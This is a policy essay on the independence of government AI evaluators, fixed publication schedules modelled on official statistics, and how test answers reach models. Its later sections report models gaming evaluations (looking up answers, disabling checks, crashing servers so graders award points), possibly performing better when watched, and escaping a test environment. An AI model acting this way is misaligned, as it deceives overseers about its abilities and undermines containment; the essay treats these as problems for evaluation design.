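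A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes its AI decisions. Transformer's account of the spring and early summer supports this. When the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers reached by arguing among themselves. An evaluator with offices nearer theirs might have had more influence.

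Some people also hope that the move will bring more money. The AP puts the American budget at one-eighth of the British one, but counts only the $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, for a total of about $15 million in 2026, and says that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

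Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but the June pause did keep results from the public. The claim that officials did this to please the industry is an inference, and the export controls on Anthropic are some evidence against it.

The government could coordinate more closely with its AI evaluators without controlling what they publish. American statistical agencies brief their departments constantly, but the Trust Regulation forbids those departments from clearing or rewriting the agencies' releases. The reported arrangements at CAISSI include no such rule.

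### London and Brussels

The UK institute is also close to the head of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Like CAISI, the institute has no statute that fixes its director's term, guarantees its budget or stops a minister from holding back a report.

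In practice, UK AISI has done better. It published its own results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in the summer of 2026, after CAISI had reportedly received its instruction. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This is better evidence of the institute's skill than of its independence, since each company decides what goes into its own document. A government could end the institute's freedom to publish without changing any law, much as Canada's government ended the compulsory census in 2010.

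The EU AI Office has far stronger powers over companies, but it is part of the European Commission, whose leaders are politicians nominated by national governments. The Commission controls the Office's budget and makes the enforcement decisions. The Office's permanent officials have civil-service protection that Burns lacked. The AI Act sets up a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Office to dangerous models, and it lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. The American and British evaluators have no such check in law.

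The Act does not explicitly call for audits of companies' own evaluation procedures (Fortune, 2026). But developers can comply with it by following a code of practice, which requires those whose models may pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access.

Eurostat offers a model for stronger protection. Like the Office, it is a Commission department, but EU law gives its director-general the final say over statistical methods and releases. Lawmakers could give the Office's chief evaluator the same authority over tests. This would be harder to apply, because an AI test can lead to a fine that the Commission has to defend in court. A sensible division would let the evaluator decide the test result and the Commission decide the penalty.

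### What evaluators owe the companies

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release, according to Fortune (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That same month the Commerce Department removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without explaining why, Transformer reports.

Because such agreements are voluntary, a company that disliked a report could stop sharing models before release, and the evaluator could then test only what the public can buy. No company is known to have done this. In the known interruption, the UK institute went 17 days without new models, reportedly at the White House's request.

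In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) concludes that CAISI's evaluations "are not independent of industry influence". Her evidence is the voluntary agreements and CAISI's description of itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. These facts show that companies can put pressure on CAISI and that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but not that pressure has changed a result.

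Evaluators also hire from the companies they test. They can hardly avoid it, because nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, as Hatheway notes. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, where Leung also worked. People with that background know how developers train and test models, which evaluators need to know. But they may also feel loyal to their former employers or hope to return. American ethics law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, and an evaluator could also bar staff from testing a former employer's models for a few years after they leave it.

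Burns's case points to a different danger. His past at Anthropic gave a hostile White House a reason to remove him, which is the only known harm it caused.

Companies have lobbied both for and against outside testing. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety protocols and hire outside auditors. It argued that the federal government should set such rules. The governor vetoed the bill. In June 2026, days before the Journal's story, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an article by the advocacy group Fathom, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those moving towards independent verification.

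The two positions are compatible if companies want one federal evaluator instead of many state regimes. The draft Great American AI Act combined those aims, with $100 million for CAISI and a provision to override state laws. That may be why OpenAI supports the centre, but this is a guess. OpenAI may simply think customers will trust a model more if a credible body has tested it.

The evidence about the executive order has a similar gap. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final version gave it 30. The shorter period benefits developers, but Gizmodo doesn't report who asked for the change.

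### What the Supreme Court has left of removal protection

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill to put the centre into law, also calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Moving the centre would bring other conflicts, since the War Department, for instance, buys AI models and has been in a public dispute with one of the companies that make them. Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from dismissing the director or holding back a report.

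The traditional protection is a fixed term with removal only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court made this protection much harder to provide on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected them. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power. The ruling also weakens the case for the bill that would protect the heads of statistical agencies.

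An evaluator might still escape the rule if its work does not count as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court declined to define the term fully, but said an agency exercises such power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". CAISI tests American models by consent, issues no binding rules and brings no lawsuits. Chief Justice Roberts also accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The argument would also have to overcome *Collins v. Yellen*, as it would for statistical agencies, so relying on it is risky.

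Another argument that Congress could restrict the removal of CAISSI's head rests on the post's rank. A department chooses the head, who works under the director of NIST, so the post is probably an "inferior office" under the law. Older rulings allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some inferior officers, and *Slaughter* did not settle whether those rulings still hold.

Both arguments get weaker if Congress gives the centre power to demand models, license auditors or block a release. The more such power Congress gives the centre, therefore, the less likely the courts are to let Congress protect its director from dismissal, and vice versa.

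The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors because the first national banks had enjoyed similar independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that future cases may depend on whether an office has a counterpart from the founding era. AI testing has no obvious counterpart. The Constitution does let Congress fix the standard of weights and measures, but early Congresses left that work largely to executive departments.

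*Cook* also restated an older rule that an officer with a fixed term must get notice and a chance to respond before being removed. It isn't clear how much this helps an official whom the president may dismiss at will. If Congress gave the director a fixed term and the rule applied, the government would have to give written reasons for the removal, which it didn't have to do in Burns's case.

Rules about publication look more promising. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress could require the centre to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days of completing it, with a security exception that officials would have to justify to a congressional committee. Such a rule would deal with the June instruction directly and would work even if the director had no protection.

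Congress could also place an evaluator under its own control. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the *Slaughter* majority as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. An AI evaluator of this kind could publish findings against the White House's wishes, though under a 1986 ruling it could not enforce anything. It would also depend on Congress for money, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its funds.

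### A clearinghouse for auditors

*Slaughter* is one of the rulings that prompted the Federation of American Scientists to propose a clearinghouse that would assign private auditors to developers. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from developers that opt in. Auditors would have less reason to please a developer, because the developer could not hire a more lenient auditor next time.

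Good evidence for this comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to how the auditors were assigned.

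Such a system can be hard to get into law. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex bonds, because the banks that issued the bonds were choosing and paying their own raters. The final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their raters.

The clearinghouse would also have weaknesses. A developer that expects a bad audit could decline to opt in. The fees would come from a handful of companies, so losing one would hurt its budget. The president could probably dismiss the clearinghouse's head, which would expose the head to pressure over which auditing firms to accredit. Drawing auditors by lot would at least limit the pressure over who tests whom. And if several firms hold copies of a secret test, it could leak from more places.

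A related proposal in Tech Policy Press would create a pooled fund, possibly managed by an independent body, with eligibility rules for assessors and approved testing methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department, run by an outside contractor. Such a centre could compete with industry for staff, and the president could not dismiss them directly. But Commerce would still write the contract and set the budget, so unless the contract gave the centre the right to publish, officials could silence it as easily as they reportedly silenced CAISI in June.

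## Would fixed release dates keep AI evaluations honest?

In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. CAISI had never announced release dates for them, so no report was officially late. Inflation figures come out at a scheduled time, and if that month's figure had been held back, traders would have noticed within a minute.

Traders would notice because statistical agencies publish a release calendar, which lists the dates and times of upcoming results. A government with a calendar can't quietly hold a bad figure until after an election or release a good one early to distract from a scandal. The calendar also gives everyone the number at the same moment, provided nobody gets it early. Preventing early access took longest, and the best-known failure involved cotton figures.

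### The window blind

In the early 1900s the US Department of Agriculture's cotton crop estimates moved prices across the country. Three officials settled the national figure shortly before its release at noon, when the commodity markets stopped trading for an hour. They were then free to leave the building. One of them, Edwin Holmes, met the New York cotton trader Louis Van Riper and told him the number, according to AgriNews (2024), which draws on a history by Rich Allen of the department's statistics service.

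Rumours of insider trading spread in 1904. John Hyde, the head of the bureau, did not believe them, but to show that the system was sound he ordered all three men to stay in the work area until the release. Holmes and Van Riper then agreed on a likely figure in advance and used a window blind as a signal. A blind at the middle of the window meant the official number was close to their guess, and other positions meant it was higher or lower.

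The scheme collapsed by accident. On 2 June 1905, after Holmes had set the blind, a colleague asked to reconsider the estimate, and the three men changed it. Van Riper, who had already traded on the first number, complained by telegram that the published report was "fraudulent", and his explanation revealed that he had known the earlier figure. Agriculture Secretary James Wilson gave the case to the Secret Service, dismissed Holmes and pressed for criminal charges, as he wrote in *Letter from James Wilson to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905). Five days later Wilson wrote again, calling Holmes a "scoundrel" and discussing whether to remove Hyde as well.

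Hyde's rule had confined people but left them able to communicate with the outside, and the department's later procedure also cut off their communication. By 1920 it was locking the crop board into a room with guards at the doors, according to a newspaper article of the time, *American Crop Reports*. Today visitors to the room leave their phones in lockers and pass through a metal detector and a double set of doors, while staff work through the night on the estimates. The department used to let reporters in too. A farmer who visited in 1996 and again in 2024 told AgriNews that it stopped because reporters could pass on a key number slightly before everyone else got it.

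### The rules today

The main American rule is the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). It now covers 36 economic indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Each agency must publish the dates and times of the coming year's releases. It may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must then explain why. It must release its indicators at one or two fixed times of day. It should publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe, partly because finished figures may leak while they await release.

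The president gets each figure as soon as it is ready, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Anyone else may see it at most 30 minutes early, under security conditions that the head of the agency sets. Officials outside the agency had to wait an hour after the release before commenting, until the Office of Management and Budget (2024) cut the wait to 30 minutes. An agency that wants an exception must ask the same office, which is part of the White House. An administration could therefore approve its own delay, but the public would see that the release date had changed.

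The International Monetary Fund applies a lighter version. Countries that subscribe to its Special Data Dissemination Standard, created in 1996 after Mexico's financial crisis, must publish release calendars for their main economic data and disclose which officials see the data before release. A country can therefore give its finance minister the figures a day early and still comply, provided that it discloses this.

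### What early access did to the pound

Until 2017, British ministers and their advisers saw many official figures 24 hours before the public. The number of people with early access to the GDP figure rose from ten or eleven between 2006 and 2009 to about 50 by 2015. For some data, the number passed 100. The Office for National Statistics ended the practice on 1 July 2017, with rare exceptions for people who need a figure to make a decision, such as a few Bank of England officials just before an interest-rate vote. The Bank ended early access to its own statistics later that month.

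This let economists compare before and after. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, studied prices of pound-dollar futures around ten regular British announcements from 2012 to 2019. For each release they calculated the surprise, (*A* − *E*)/*σ*, where *A* is the published figure, *E* is the median forecast of professional forecasters and *σ* is the usual size of the gap between them. Before a release, ordinary traders can't know whether the surprise will be positive or negative. If the price is already moving in the right direction, some traders probably know something about the figure.

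Four of the statistics office's releases moved the market, and before July 2017 three of them (retail sales, consumer prices and industrial production) showed this early drift. It began about half an hour before publication and made up 42 percent of the total price movement on average. Two private surveys of purchasing managers, which no official saw early, also moved the market, but prices did not drift before they were published. After the policy change, the drift before the official releases fell by about 94 percent, and the price reaction at publication grew by 32 percent.

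The study can't prove that anyone leaked, since some traders may forecast better than others. But good forecasters would not have become worse in the same month that ministers stopped receiving early copies. Kurov and colleagues also found no sign that the Brexit referendum explained the results. The 94 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the change. It rests on only 30 months of data after the reform, and the method compares later drift with patterns estimated from the earlier years, which tends to make later drift look somewhat smaller even if nothing has changed. That bias can't explain why the reaction at publication grew, particularly as the market's reaction to the private surveys and to American announcements shrank over the same period.

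An earlier paper by the same three economists and Georg Strasser, *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2018), looked at stock-index and Treasury futures around 30 American announcements. Of the 20 that moved markets, nine showed drift. It again started about half an hour before the release and made up about 40 percent of the total price movement. Announcements with looser security tended to show more drift. This comparison is weaker than the British one because the announcements differ in other ways too, and the later paper found no drift in the pound-dollar market before American releases.

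Andreas Georgiou, a statistician prosecuted by Greece, has since argued that early access is wrong in principle because it damages trust and lets officials profit. In 2020 he listed Canada, France, Germany and the United States among the countries that still allowed it.

### Failures since 2024

In *Report on Procedures and Practices*, an outside review, Swirsky, Arora and colleagues (2024) report that the Bureau of Labor Statistics went more than ten years without a reportable release incident. The bureau then had two serious failures just over three months apart, which the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General describes in *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026).

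In May 2024 a contractor started a file transfer two minutes too soon, before a safeguard had switched on. New software bypassed the firewall, and inflation data went online 31 minutes early. Users on 72 internet providers' networks accessed the data before the official release time.

The August failure involved the bureau's annual correction of its job count, which it makes by checking the count against fuller records from employers. The bureau calls this a benchmark revision, a term unrelated to AI benchmarks. On 21 August its software blocked the new figure because one file carried the previous day's date. Staff gave the figure to people who rang or wrote to ask about it, while everyone else waited 34 minutes. An informal policy allowed staff to share a figure once its scheduled release time had passed, and nobody had considered that the time might pass without a release. The bureau had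 rehearsed a late release the day before, but staff did not follow the plan. They must now wait for an "all clear" confirming that a figure is public before they share it.

The 2025 government shutdown broke the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release calendar. The September jobs report, due on 3 October, came out on 20 November, according to the bureau's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*. The bureau issued no inflation report for October, and its tables show a dash with a footnote giving the reason. Nobody had collected the data, but the calendar made the gap obvious.

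At 8:20 p.m. on a Thursday in January 2026, President Trump posted a chart that put private-sector job growth "since January" at 654,000. The total matched figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was due to publish the next morning, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026). Presidents are briefed on the figures in advance but are supposed to keep them confidential (Fortune, 2026). The White House called the disclosure inadvertent and said it was reviewing its procedures, while Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them" (CBS News, 2026). Markets did not visibly react, perhaps because the chart gave only part of the report. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, told CBS that premature disclosure can lead to fines or prison, but that past offenders had mostly faced little punishment.

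Many people handle a figure before its release, and in these cases most of them made honest mistakes. The surest protection is for fewer people to know the figure, and for less time.

### Why an AI evaluator can't copy the calendar

A statistical agency can promise its October inflation figure for a particular morning in November because it knows when the data period ends. An AI evaluator doesn't know when the next important model will arrive, because the developer chooses the launch date and can change it. The evaluator often has only a short time to test before launch. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute calls rigorous testing on tight timelines a key challenge, particularly before launch. It responded by testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a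 report. If they turn up something worrying, testing by hand takes another week or two. The deepest work, in which experts attack the model's safeguards or researchers measure how much the model helps people do dangerous tasks, can take several weeks more.

The developer may also see the results first. This is useful because a company that learns of a hole in its safeguards can close it before launch. But the company also learns its scores, and can then choose which findings to quote in its announcement, or launch before the evaluator has finished the more damaging tests. A developer with a week's notice can prepare a response, as a British minister could with a day's notice of bad unemployment figures, but it can also change the product.

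Someone who knew an evaluation's findings before release might also trade on them. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, quoted the market value of the model's developer, Z.ai. No study like Kurov's exists for AI evaluations, and the effect may be small because investors can try a public model themselves.

### Three substitutes

An evaluator could promise to publish its results a fixed number of days after a model's release, whatever they are. The developer would still choose the launch date but would not control the interval. This would most directly address selective publication. Suppose half of an evaluator's findings please its government, and it publishes 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. Three-quarters of its published reports will then be favorable to the government, even if every report is accurate. With a fixed deadline, readers could see which reports were missing.

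An evaluator that promised to publish on fixed dates could still avoid an awkward report by never testing the model, if it were free to choose which models to test. To prevent this, it would need a rule written in advance, for example that it tests every new model whose developer calls it the company's most capable, plus any model above a stated level of use. It would also have to define what counts as a release, because companies often open a model to selected customers first and keep updating it afterwards.

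Regular rounds, in which the evaluator tests all entrants at the same time, would restore a fixed calendar. NIST has long run such rounds for other technologies. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose one for language models, based on school mathematics Olympiads. Organisers would publish the rules but keep the problems and their types secret. Developers would commit to one version of their model before the organisers revealed any problems, and the organisers would run every entry on the same software. Afterwards they would publish the problems and the code so that others could check the results.

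Committing to one version matters because a developer that tests many and reports only the best can gain points from luck. Cruz and Aji cite research showing that companies tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, before releasing one. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 4 points above the average.

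Nobody has tried the proposal yet, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge its limits. A small set of problems may happen to suit one company. Organisers can hold a model constant if they have its weights, but if they access it over the internet, the company could alter it during the test. Timing is the larger difficulty for a government. If rounds took place once a year, a model launched the week after one would go untested for most of its commercial life. Quarterly rounds would help, but evaluators would have to write new problems every three months.

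With pre-commitment, an evaluator fixes its tests and methods before it knows any result. It can commit to the questions without revealing them by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. The evaluator would also publish how many attempts each model gets, how it will combine the scores and what it will do if it finds an error. Cruz and Aji suggest disclosing the error, correcting it and rerunning every model. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 with a test suite fixed in advance.

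Pre-commitment makes it harder to choose methods that give convenient results, a practice that is hard to detect in official statistics, but it doesn't set a release date. An evaluator could fix its methods in January, get an embarrassing result in March and never publish it. It could also publish hashes for five tests and later reveal only the one that gave the answer it wanted. To prevent this, it would have to state which hash belongs to which evaluation.

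An evaluator that can adopt only one of the three should probably start with the fixed interval, since CAISI's failures have been delay and silence. Pre-commitment takes little work to add. Rounds are best for careful comparisons between models and could run once or twice a year alongside the other two.

### A model launched without notice

Suppose a company releases a powerful model on Tuesday 2 March 2027, and the evaluator learns of it from the company's website. With a fixed interval and pre-commitment, the timetable might be as follows.

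| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The evaluator publishes its rule on which models it tests, its scoring method, its deadlines and the hash of its secret test. |
| 2 March (day 0) | The company launches the model. The evaluator confirms that its rule covers the model, announces the dates of two reports and records the version it will test. |
| 8 March (day 6) | The automated tests finish. The evaluator sends the company its test settings, without the scores. |
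| 16 March, 10 a.m. (day 14) | The first report appears, marked as preliminary. |
| 16 March to mid-April | Staff test the model by hand, and experts attack its safeguards if the first results justify it. |
| 27 April, 10 a.m. (day 56) | The full report appears and explains any change from the first. |

The intervals come from the British institute's estimates. These may be optimistic now that models can work on a single task for many hours, but the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 appeared only a week after launch. If two weeks proved too short, the evaluator could lengthen the interval for future models, but it should not do so for a model it has already begun to test. The directive on economic indicators takes a similar approach, with an early figure clearly marked as preliminary and revisions on a set schedule.

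The company sees the settings first because evaluators make mistakes, such as running the model with too short a limit on its answers. A company that doesn't know its scores can't tell which corrections would help it, so it has to report every error it finds, including any that worked in its favour. It would get the scores 30 minutes before the public. If testers found a dangerous flaw in the safeguards, they would tell the company that day so that it could act, which is also why the Bank of England may still see some figures early. The company would have to agree not to mention the finding in its marketing before the report appeared.

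The evaluator might fail to get access to the model, or might not have enough staff because three companies launched in the same week. It should still say publicly on 16 March that it has not tested the model, and explain why. A missing result is a poor outcome, but reporting it lets readers ask about it.

If the company had offered the model for testing in February, the same deadlines would apply, and the evaluator would check in March that the version on sale was the one it had tested. Early access would give the evaluator more time without giving the company a say in when the report came out.

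### Findings that are too dangerous to publish on time

Unlike an unemployment figure, a report on an AI model can help attackers. If testers discover that a model will write working attacks against a common kind of server, publishing the details on day 14 could do harm. Cruz and Aji accept this for security-sensitive tasks and suggest delaying their release, removing the dangerous passages or coordinating disclosure with those who can fix the problem.

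All of these change what the evaluator publishes on the date without moving the date itself. The evaluator could publish the overall result on day 14 and withhold the technical details. Some officials would object that attackers could take a gap in the report as a sign that there is something to find. The evaluator can avoid this by withholding the technical annex of every report for the same period, say 90 days, so that its absence reveals nothing about a particular model. In rare cases, even the score may be too sensitive to publish. The evaluator should then announce that it has postponed the result, name the official who decided this and give a date for reviewing the decision. Officials could still abuse this exception, but they would have to name who was responsible and renew it in public, which nobody had to do when CAISI's reports stopped.

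### Developers who prepare for the date

A company that knows when a test will take place can train for it. How much this matters depends on what the company knows about the content. If it knows only that the test will cover computer security, the obvious way to prepare is to make the model better at computer security, which would make a higher score deserved. If it knows the format and has seen earlier questions, it can train on close copies and raise the score without much improving the model. Cruz and Aji would therefore keep even the types of task secret. This gets harder with each round, because developers learn from each published set of problems what the organisers like to ask.

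A release calendar also fixes only the day results appear. Under the timetable above, the company knows a report will come out on 16 March but not which day the evaluator will run each test. The evaluator can use ordinary customer accounts so the company can't easily recognise it. A month later, the evaluator could repeat part of the test without warning. A large drop in scores would suggest that the company had offered a stronger or more careful version while it expected to be watched.

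Rounds are easier to exploit, since every developer knows when they begin and can delay a launch until its model is ready for the next one. A company could also launch a weaker model just after a round, knowing that months will pass before anyone compares it with its rivals. The fixed interval removes that advantage because it starts at launch, whenever that is.

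## How do the answers to a government test reach a model?

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 with a coding test that it had written itself and kept private. Secrecy is the usual defence against contamination, and it works against a developer training on the questions. But *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five routes by which answers can reach a model, and secrecy blocks only one of them.

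### Five routes

Direct contamination is the simple case, in which a test item gets into the training data, either verbatim or reworded. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, a fairly small model matched GPT-4's scores after training on rephrased test questions. Software that searches for identical strings of words tends to miss such copies.

In derivative contamination, the questions stay secret but the model has read the material they came from. This could affect MedChemBench, a drug-chemistry benchmark that OpenAI introduced in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* Its 99 questions come from 117 papers and patents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026). One question asks the model to predict a drug study's later results from its early ones. A model that has read the study may remember the later results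 instead of predicting them, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't rule out earlier exposure to the published material.

Temporal contamination happens when a later event reveals the answer to a test question. Suppose an evaluator writes a question in 2025 that asks which gene probably causes a certain disease, given the evidence so far. Researchers identify the gene in 2026. A model trained in 2027 can then answer by recalling the discovery instead of weighing the evidence, even though the question never leaked.

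Distributional contamination occurs when the test items are new, but the model has seen so many of the same form that it can answer without the reasoning they are meant to test. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which models that scored high on mathematical word problems often failed once the researchers changed the names and numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

In the fifth route, acquired contamination, a model that can use tools finds the answer during the test. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to one of its hacking challenges in a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident.

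Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination depends on what the test is for. If MedChemBench is meant to measure reasoning about new compounds, a remembered result inflates the score. But if a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a poison, it doesn't matter whether the model works out the recipe or remembers it from a journal.

### Why secrecy closes only one of them

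Withholding a test stops developers from collecting its items, but the training data can still include the published papers behind them. The answer to a question can also become known after the evaluator writes it. A model may already be familiar with a common type of problem, and an agent may be able to look up the answer.

Evaluators can write questions whose answers no single source contains. They can also ask about matters that were still unresolved when the model's training ended, but they must then trust the developer's stated end date, because outsiders can't verify it.

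For familiar patterns, the evaluator can prepare altered versions of its questions before scoring and report both results. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right and 75 of 100 altered ones. If the two sets are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100), or about 5 percentage points. A gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to luck, though a gap of 5 easily could be. Even a 15-point gap doesn't prove that familiar patterns raised the original score, since the altered questions may be harder.

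Acquired answers are the easiest kind to look for because the evidence is in the evaluator's own logs. But each check covers only one run. Someone who uses the same benchmark next month with internet access has to check again, so the benchmark's designers can't certify it as safe in advance.

### What evaluators disclose

To find out how much of this evaluators report, Angulo and colleagues gave two outside coders a manual and 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' descriptions of their new models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document. The disclosure rates cover the 38 documents that remained after exclusions.

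Five documents (13 percent), none of them system cards, fully reported the elicitation budget, meaning the effort the tester let the model put in, such as its computing budget and number of attempts. Full reporting required identifying the software that ran the test and giving at least two further details. The usual failing was incomplete reporting, since 92 percent of documents gave at least part of this information. Only 5 percent properly addressed direct contamination, and none dealt with all five routes.

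The coders often disagreed. The study measures their agreement with kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. On the 29 documents in the main round, observed agreement averaged about 76 percent, with partial credit for near misses. Chance would have produced about 69 percent, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.2. Across the eight things coded, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21.

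Some of those low values are misleading. When almost every document says nothing about a subject, kappa can be low even though both coders nearly always record "absent". But the coders really did disagree about acquired answers, and in more than half of the disputed cases they differed on whether the question applied to the evaluation. One of the study's authors settled the disputes behind the published rates, and a more generous reading of what counts as identifying the software could have raised the 13 percent figure.

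The finding that full disclosure is rare looks solid because the shortfall is so large. But the weak agreement suggests that if a government made such disclosures compulsory, two inspectors working from the same rules might disagree about whether a company had complied.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

In 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its past agent evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the work for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test is built. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

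There were too many logs for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving each log to three AI models, along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution. Each model rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that cheating had occurred, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which the cheating had apparently succeeded.

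| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only satisfied the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

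CAISI calls it solution contamination when a model cheats by looking up an answer, which belongs to the acquired route. Disabling a check or crashing a server is another kind of cheating, grader gaming, in which the model makes the scoring program award the point without learning anything about the answer. Cutting off the internet helps with solution contamination, but grader gaming calls for a better scoring program.

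Grader gaming had the highest rate, on a version of CVE-Bench that CAISI had not published and that included private tasks. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented it, because the models didn't need to have seen them before to game the grader.

These low rates are averages over several models, so they can understate the effect on a single model. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench tasks, producing 2,490 logs. All five successful cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini and raised its score by one percentage point, which could change the order of two closely matched models.

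The figures are also minimums, because CAISI's reviewers may have missed cases. The logs came from evaluations run for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. The models in these logs are much weaker than today's, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

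CAISI then moved its coding evaluations entirely offline and limited internet use in its cybersecurity evaluations to software installation and approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote unclear instructions. On Cybench, for example, it had never told models not to look up the answers. CAISI had given models internet access on SWE-bench, and it learned that other evaluators had not only by reading their logs. The audit found that most reports omit this kind of detail.

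Cutting a model off from the internet works only if the model cannot get out of its test environment. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of theirs and into another company's systems. An evaluator therefore needs monitoring outside the environment as well as logs from inside it.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Questions can also leak through the people and companies that handle them, including those who write them and those who pay for them. FrontierMath is a private benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode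 to illustrate what can go wrong when a benchmark is hidden.

Besides having a financial interest, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see both the problems and the solutions, as Epoch explained in January 2025. Epoch would withhold only the solutions to a set of about 50 problems, which was still being finalised. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's contract had stopped it from revealing the arrangement earlier, and some of the mathematicians said they hadn't known about it when they wrote their problems.

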